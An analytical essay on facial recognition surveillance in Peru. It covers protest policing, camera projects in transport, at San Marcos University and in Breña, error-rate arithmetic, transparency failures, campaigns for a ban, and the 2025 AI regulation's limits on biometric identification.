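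This was a careful conclusion from an organisation with good reason to suspect worse. It also pointed out that RENIEC's apps proved that a national collection of faces existed, which the police might one day search. The guide advised protesters to wear masks because the cameras in Peru could not recognise covered faces. That advice was reasonable in 2021, but it is less safe to rely on now because developers have since trained their software on masked faces.

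In September 2025, before the "Generation Z" marches against the government on the 27th and 28th, the police said they would connect facial recognition to street cameras and drones, compare faces with lists of the most wanted, and pick out people who caused disorder. They said that those who tried to create violence would be "identified and punished". Camacho Gutiérrez (2025) describes the plan in *Uso de sistemas de reconocimiento facial y ciberpatrullaje en contextos de protesta*, a submission to a United Nations expert on behalf of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation.

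The police's stated aim of finding people who attack officers was legitimate, since such attacks are crimes. But a camera has to scan the whole crowd to find one attacker, and most of the people it scans are exercising a right. Someone unsure whether the police will store that scan may stay at home.

Camacho Gutiérrez relies on press reports of what the police said beforehand, and did not know whether anyone had been prosecuted as a result. Her section on Argentina has stronger evidence, part of a criminal investigation file published by the news site Infobae. In that file, software gave a 99.19% probability that a person filmed at a protest was the person in a stored photograph. Nothing comparable has emerged from Peru. The announcement makes it likely that the Peruvian police had some working system in 2025, but whether they identified individual protesters is unconfirmed.

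### Transport and the installations of 2026

Transport projects would bring facial recognition to far more people. La Cámara's *24000 unidades de transporte publico tendran camaras de vigilancia* reported a plan by the transport minister, Pérez Reyes, to put cameras with facial recognition inside and outside 24,000 public transport vehicles in Lima and neighbouring Callao. The urban transport authority, ATU, would hold the recordings. Pérez Reyes said the cameras would help find criminals by detecting people as they boarded. The government was still preparing the emergency decree that the plan needed, and the announcement does not show that any cameras were installed.

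ATU made more progress on a smaller project. Crónica Viva's *ATU presenta cámaras con reconocimiento facial para fortalecer seguridad en UNMSM* (2026) reported that ATU began testing facial recognition cameras at gate 1 of San Marcos University on 24 June 2026. It was to deliver 21 of them for the main entrances and the perimeter, with 4K resolution, automatic tracking and a powerful zoom. The cameras, which do not monitor metro passengers, are part of ATU's compensation to the university for the construction of Line 2 of the metro, along with a new fence, street lighting and a fibre-optic network.

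ATU's president, David Hernández Salazar, argued that the cameras would extend surveillance to the outside of the campus and help prevent crime there. More than 40,000 people study or work at San Marcos, so the request for better lighting and cameras on the surrounding avenues is understandable. Facial recognition is harder to justify on that basis, because a camera with a good zoom can record a robbery without identifying everyone who walks through the gate, and the announcement left out whose faces the system would search for and who would control the list.

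Breña, a small district near the centre of Lima, opened a monitoring centre in September. *Nuevo Centro de monitoreo en Breña presenta cámaras con inteligencia artificial* (O'Hara, 2026) reports that the centre had 40 cameras in operation and planned to have 200 by the end of the year. The new equipment can tell people from vehicles, and can capture and compare faces. The municipality said this would help to identify and follow people involved in crimes. It also promised faster responses to emergencies and cited compliance with "the protocols and current regulations", without naming any.

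Breña's centres were due to be connected to the police, but this had not happened when the new one opened. Until then, the district would have needed its own set of faces for comparison, and the authority stated in 2022 that a municipality may not identify people biometrically on its own account. It is also unclear whether all 40 working cameras have the recognition function. The evidence that Breña installed facial recognition is therefore stronger than the evidence that its operators were using it.

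In the same month, Carolina Mannucci, a candidate for mayor of the district of San Miguel, proposed facial recognition cameras, as O'Hara reported in *Mannucci propone cámaras con reconocimiento facial en San Miguel* (2026). According to Verástegui's *¿LIMA TENDRÁ TOQUE DE QUEDA?* (2026), Lima declared a 60-day security emergency and promised more video surveillance. It also presented a monitoring centre with 41 cameras covering about 44 kilometres of main roads in the north of the city, according to Panamericana Televisión's *Reggiardo presenta Guardia Municipal y promete mayor vigilancia contra la delincuencia* (2026).

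A "smart" camera can count people without identifying them. In November 2026 the city placed 15 cameras with artificial intelligence at the entrances to Mesa Redonda and the Central Market, two crowded shopping areas, for the Christmas season. 24 Horas' *Municipalidad de Lima despliega plan Navidad Segura con cámaras IA y drones* (2026) gives their purpose as controlling the number of people inside and spotting risks. Officials and journalists often use "artificial intelligence" for both counting and identifying people, so the total number of smart cameras will overstate how many recognise faces.

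National politicians wanted to join these separate networks. Keiko Fujimori's party planned to introduce a security system called C5i within 100 days of taking office, although former officials said in Correo's *Seguridad, El Niño y ajuste fiscal* (2026) that it could take 1,000 days. Fujimori announced a video surveillance system in her first address as president on 28 July, according to Panamericana Televisión's *Keiko Fujimori y su plan para combatir el crimen* (2026).

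A bill from the deputy Verónica Yonz would integrate the cameras of the police, regional governments, municipalities and other public bodies, and a police centre called CENVIR would coordinate them. According to Correo's *Congreso* (2026), the aim is to share information and respond to crime more quickly. This is sensible, since a thief can cross several districts in a few minutes. The bill would also give the police a single source of video to search with their own collection of faces, so the rules for such searches would matter more than the number of cameras in any one district.

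### Do the cameras identify anyone?

The best Peruvian figures date from 2017 to 2019. In *Guía de estandarización con especificaciones técnicas de las cámaras de video vigilancia*, a thesis on the police facial recognition section in Lima, Llerena Yupanqui and La Madrid Aliaga (2022) counted 776 requests to identify people in municipal footage during those years. The section resolved 28 of them (3.6%), or about nine a year.

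Llerena Yupanqui and La Madrid Aliaga gave three causes: poor camera placement, image quality and staff management. A camera high on a pole, for example, mostly films the tops of heads. They proposed a guide to standard camera specifications and positions. The 2020 camera regulation already included a similar rule on placement.

The 3.6% figure does not measure the accuracy of facial recognition software, because a request could also fail if the picture was useless, the suspect was in no database, or nobody had time to look at it. Cameras and software have improved a lot since 2019, and the 4K equipment at San Marcos should produce much better images, so the figure is a poor guide to what the police can do now. It still seems to be the only measured result available, because the officials who announced the 2026 systems cited cameras, kilometres and resolutions, and no newer count of successful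 identifications appears to be public.

A different problem with live identification is that wanted people are rare. In an illustrative example that does not describe any Peruvian system, cameras scan 100,000 faces in a day, and 10 of them belong to people on a watchlist. If the software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of everybody else, it produces 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve is right.

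In general, the share of alerts that are correct is *dw* / (*dw* + *f*(*n* − *w*)), where *n* is the number of faces scanned, *w* the number of wanted people among them, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alerts per face. Because *w* is so small, this share depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising detection from 90% to 99% would find, on average, about one more wanted person a day. Cutting the false alert rate to 0.01% would leave 10 false alerts, and roughly half of all alerts would be correct. At 0.001%, there would be one false alert for every nine correct ones.

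Current software can achieve a false-match rate well below 0.1% per face with clear frontal photographs and a short watchlist, so the first version of the example probably overstates the errors of a well-run modern system. But street cameras rarely capture such photographs, and bad light and high angles contributed to the problems in the thesis. The length of the watchlist matters just as much. A false-match rate of one in a million per comparison gives 0.1% per face when the list has 1,000 names, and about 1% when it has 10,000. Applying the example to Lima would require the city's threshold, the size of its watchlist and a test on its own footage.

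A false alert also does less damage if a person checks it. Izquierdo Carrasco describes a trial in 2017 and 2018 in which police in South Wales did this. They scanned about 500,000 faces on more than 50 occasions, usually against watchlists of 400 to 800 people. An operator checked each possible match before telling officers on the street, who then made their own judgement. The system immediately deleted the biometric data of everyone who did not match. England's High Court found the trial lawful in 2019, but the Court of Appeal partly reversed this in 2020 because the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras.

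Human checks become harder to sustain as a system grows. If each of the 24,000 vehicles in the transport plan scanned 300 passengers a day (again an invented figure), the system would scan 7.2 million faces daily. A false-match rate of 0.001% would produce 72 false alerts a day, and a rate of 0.1% would produce 7,200. Somebody would have to deal with each alert while the bus moved on to its next stop.

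## Legal authority, secrecy and calls for a ban from 2021 to 2026

Facial recognition would need a legal basis even if it never misidentified anyone. Villena Fernández Baca (2026) wrote mainly about spyware in *Poder público sin habilitación constitucional*, but he began from a principle that also applies to cameras. When the state watches people, it exercises a public power that can limit their rights. It therefore needs a law authorising the surveillance, a legitimate and proportionate reason for it, and independent oversight of how officials use it. Fighting crime can be a legitimate aim, but in his view officials cannot justify every method by invoking it.

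The main questions about a public facial recognition system are which law authorises it, whether it is proportionate, and who can inspect it.

Peruvian law permits street cameras and often requires them, which makes it easy to misjudge what operators have legal authority to do. Villena argues that a camera's effect on rights depends on where it is, what it is for, how long the operator keeps the images, and whether the system analyses them automatically or connects to other databases. An ordinary camera may only discourage theft on one corner, but if the operator connects it to facial recognition and police files, the network can track people across a city. On this argument, permission to film people does not also authorise operators to identify them.

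The scale of facial recognition is a good reason to want a specific law for it, even though a police officer needs no special law to stand in the street with a photograph and look for a wanted man. The officer compares a few passers-by with a few faces and forgets the rest, while a camera can compare everybody with a long list and keep a record.

### The AlSur study and Gamarra

AlSur, a consortium of Latin American digital rights organisations, looked into how many governments had such a law. Its members surveyed nine countries in April and May 2021. Dilmar Villena collected the Peruvian data, and Venturini and Garay reported the results in *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*. For each system, the researchers filled in a standard form on its purpose, status, suppliers, contract and legal basis, and on any public consultation, impact study or outside audit. They used information requests,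 interviews, web searches and local contacts. They left out systems in private places such as shops and banks.

They found 38 systems, of which 22 were active, eight were forthcoming, three were pilots and five had been shut down or never started. Courts had stopped two of those five, both in Brazil. Only 14 of the 38 had a legal rule that supposedly authorised them. Most of these rules covered other matters, such as ordinary video surveillance or fare evasion, and officials had interpreted them broadly to include facial recognition.

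The only Peruvian entry was Gamarra, a large clothing market in La Victoria, where installation had been under way since 2019. The Gamarra network is probably the one behind the complaint against that district. Desarrollos Terrestres, a Peruvian company, had signed agreements with several Lima districts to install cameras and provide a monitoring system. In return, each municipality would make it easier to install telecommunications networks there.

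The Gamarra system does badly on all three legal questions. An agreement with a company cannot give a municipality powers that the law does not, and the data protection authority has since said that municipalities may not identify people biometrically on their own account. The aim was legitimate, since crowded markets attract thieves, but to establish proportionality the municipality would have to show that facial recognition catches people whom ordinary cameras and patrols miss, and that this justifies scanning every shopper. Venturini and Garay name systems in other countries that had a consultation, an impact study or an audit, but none in Peru.

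Inspection was legally possible. As Hiperderecho noted in its 2023 complaint about Lima, the data protection authority can open a case without receiving a complaint, and people can challenge its decisions in court. The authority did inspect in La Victoria, though remotely and by appointment. Exchanging cameras for network access probably also made the project harder for residents to follow, because there may have been no tender or purchase price to look up.

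One entry for Peru is almost certainly too few, because several Lima districts had begun installing or approved such cameras by then. Venturini and Garay acknowledge that their list is incomplete, so it is better evidence of how governments justify these systems than of how many exist.

They also collected reports of harm. In Buenos Aires, the system for finding fugitives had produced at least two false matches, and police held one innocent person for six days. In Brazil, organisations reported that 90% of 151 people arrested after facial recognition matches were of African descent. This figure is worrying, but it does not separate errors in the software from bias in who was on the watchlists or where police put the cameras.

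Venturini and Garay call facial recognition "perverse" in their subtitle, but their recommendations are fairly moderate. They want transparency, public debate before a system starts, and strict democratic controls based on legality, necessity and proportionality. They mention bans and moratoria elsewhere with approval but do not call for one. AlSur's *Tendencias y prácticas de vigilancia en América Latina* (2024) covers state surveillance more broadly. Villena Fernández Baca cites it for treating facial recognition and number-plate readers as surveillance, alongside phone interception.

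### How agencies answer questions

In *Vigilados en secreto*, León Pacheco tested the question of inspection by describing five subjects on which Hiperderecho had requested information. None was specifically about facial recognition, but most of the requests went to bodies that buy or run surveillance equipment:

- The Interior Ministry had received 14 million soles in September 2024 for fighting crime, and Hiperderecho asked what technology it had bought. One office replied that the request was not its responsibility and that the information "could" fall under an exception.
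- The police supplied rules from 2015 for undercover agents, but did not answer the part of the request about "virtual agents", a category that the government had created in 2023.
- The cabinet office said it had no list of the things that agencies may buy in secret, although a rule from 2018 requires such a list before they do so.
- DINI, the national intelligence directorate, described the requests it had refused as secret between 2020 and 2025. León Pacheco picks out seven, including one for the names of the staff responsible for its complaints book.
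- Lima's municipal intelligence group had taken 1,307 calls by April 2025, of which 164 came from victims of extortion. When Hiperderecho asked what software the group had bought, the city replied only that it was not appropriate to say.

Only DINI and the cabinet office more or less answered Hiperderecho's questions. The group appealed against the replies from the Interior Ministry and Lima, and the transparency tribunal had not decided either appeal by August 2025.

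León Pacheco chose these cases because they were opaque, so they cannot show how often agencies refuse to release information. In these cases, though, agencies ignored the procedure for refusing. An agency that withholds information as secret or reserved must produce the resolution that classified it and publish a register of such resolutions. She found no register on the websites of DINI, the Interior Ministry or the Defence Ministry. In 2022 the police asked whether the transparency law applied to them and were told that it did.

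Some secrecy is reasonable, as León Pacheco accepts. If the police published their watchlist, the people on it would know to avoid the cameras. But this doesn't justify hiding what a system is for, who supplied it or how often it is wrong. In July 2025 the president announced a network of 2,480 cameras with artificial intelligence licences for more than 86 million soles, or about 35,000 soles per camera. León Pacheco could find no further details a month later, so residents could not tell whether the licences were for recognising faces or only for counting people and vehicles.

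She recommends putting what agencies classify under independent control and letting people request information anonymously. People who ask about surveillance may otherwise fear becoming targets themselves.

### Who has asked for a ban

Guerrero asked for limits and prior assessment in his 2018 study with Borgioli and his 2019 letter with Morachimo. He does not call for a ban in his signed work.

Hiperderecho later went further by signing an open letter that asked governments to prohibit biometric surveillance in publicly accessible spaces. Six organisations, including Access Now, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, published the letter on 7 June 2021. Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance* names Hiperderecho and a second Peruvian organisation, the Instituto para la Sociedad de la Información y Cuarta Revolución Industrial, in a list of signatories last updated on 21 December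 2021. Guerrero is not among the individuals named, though that part of the list is incomplete.

Access Now's *Carta abierta para solicitar una prohibición global* (2021) is mainly about identification. The ban it calls for would apply to private companies as well as governments, and to transport, schools and stadiums as well as streets. The letter expresses less concern about verification, but warns that verification can produce large central databases that somebody later uses for another purpose. RENIEC's database is a good example of this risk.

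On 31 May 2024 Rubiela Gaspar Clavo of Hiperderecho and Franco Giandana Gigena of Access Now sent Peru's government signed comments on its draft regulation for Law 31814, a 2023 law that promotes artificial intelligence. In *Comentarios al Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley 31814* (2024), they asked the government to prohibit automated recognition of human features in public spaces, whatever the purpose. They argued that such systems violate the presumption of innocence and discourage people from exercising their rights.

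The clause that Gaspar Clavo and Giandana Gigena proposed is broader than their explanation of it. The explanation refers to real-time recognition, but the clause has no such limit, so it could also stop the police from searching a recording for a suspect's face after a robbery. Clavo and Gigena also wanted human rights impact studies before any deployment. The draft already required public bodies to report every three months on the AI systems they used. The two asked for a free public register that would also describe each system's tasks, data and security measures.

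Calls for a moratorium are easier to misattribute. Villena Fernández Baca proposes one for spyware in his 2026 work. On biometrics, he calls for stricter controls because people can hardly change their bodies, and mentions prohibition only in passing. Venturini and Garay cite a United Nations expert's June 2019 call for a moratorium on surveillance technology in general.

### What the AI regulation prohibits

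The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025) approved the final regulation, which the official gazette published on 9 September. According to Hiperderecho's *IA en el Perú* (2025), the regulation divides uses of AI into prohibited, high-risk but legal under certain conditions, and acceptable. The 2024 draft had classified biometric identification as high-risk. The final text prohibits some biometric identification, which is closer to what Gaspar Clavo and Giandana Gigena had asked for, though their comments may not have caused the change.

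Two law firms describe the prohibition differently. Osterling's *Nuevo marco legal para la IA en el Perú* (2025) describes it as covering real-time biometric identification in public spaces, except in exceptional cases, and separately lists mass surveillance without a legal basis. PRCP's *Se publica el reglamento de la ley* describes it as covering real-time identification "for the categorisation" of people in public spaces, with exceptions for systems that only authenticate someone's identity and for preliminary investigations of serious crimes.

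The extra words in PRCP's version could let a municipality or the police argue that the prohibition does not cover watchlists. Categorising people normally means sorting them into groups, for example by sex or age, while a watchlist camera tries to identify individuals. Osterling's version does cover watchlists, so the exceptions become important. A search for one murder suspect might count as a preliminary investigation, but it would be harder to argue this for a camera that permanently compares everyone at a university gate with a general list.

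It is also unclear how far the rules apply to the police. DLA Piper's *Regulation governing the use of artificial intelligence in Peru* reports that they exclude national defence and security. Peruvian officials define national security very broadly, as León Pacheco shows, so the police might try to claim this exemption. But Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) includes AI in security, along with health and education, in the timetable for applying the rules, which suggests that ordinary policing is not wholly exempt.

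The regulation took effect on 22 January 2026, before the tests at San Marcos University and the opening of Breña's monitoring centre, but its duties phase in over one to four years. Penalties are another weak point. A later bill on the website of the Congreso de la República would add an article to Law 31814 letting authorities punish breaches under each sector's existing rules. Its sponsors evidently thought the law did not make this power clear enough.

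Complaints under the Data Protection Law are therefore still the more established route to a fine. A new regulation for that law, Supreme Decree 016-2024-JUS, took effect in March 2025. A regulation cannot repeal part of the law it implements, so the law's exemption for public security remains.

### Strict rules, a moratorium or a ban

The data protection authority has already ruled out letting municipalities identify people on their own, so the harder question is what the law should allow the police to do.

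The security case for facial recognition is serious. León Pacheco, who criticises the state's response, writes that extortion and the murder of transport workers increased in the second half of 2024, and that insecurity reached levels not recorded for decades. A camera that recognised someone wanted for one of these murders might lead to an arrest before another murder. The software can misidentify people, but so can witnesses and police officers.

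This argument supports use under safeguards. Congress could authorise only the police to run live identification, and only against a list of people wanted on warrants for serious crimes. The police could copy the South Wales trial's human checks and immediate deletion, and would publish the numbers of correct and false alerts. But safeguards need a reliable inspector, and the La Victoria case gives little reason to expect one.

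A moratorium would make the police show that the technology works before they use it on the public. They could test it on volunteers walking past existing cameras, publish the error rates and then ask Congress for a law. The idea is attractive in Peru because officials have released so little evidence of results. If the system does work, however, a moratorium would leave some wanted people free for longer.

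The open letter rejects a moratorium on the grounds that further research would only confirm that the technology is incompatible with human rights. This makes an assumption about the technology's benefits, which nobody has properly tested in Peru. But the letter also objects that greater accuracy would make these systems more effective instruments of surveillance, and an accuracy test cannot answer that objection.

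The best case for a ban starts from there. If cameras can identify anyone instantly, some people will stay away from protests even if no official ever misuses the system. Officials will also always be tempted to find new uses for it, a worry that RENIEC's history supports. The claim that the harm always outweighs the benefit is harder to defend, because using the system for an afternoon to search for a kidnapped child is very different from scanning every bus passenger every day.

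A ban would also need inspectors, because a camera looks the same with or without recognition software. But checking whether a public body has acquired the software is easier than checking whether its operators follow the rules in every search. The open letter calls on governments to stop both buying and using such systems. Such a rule, if it also covered exchanges like the one in Gamarra, would have applied to the Anyvision system in La Victoria even while the system was idle.
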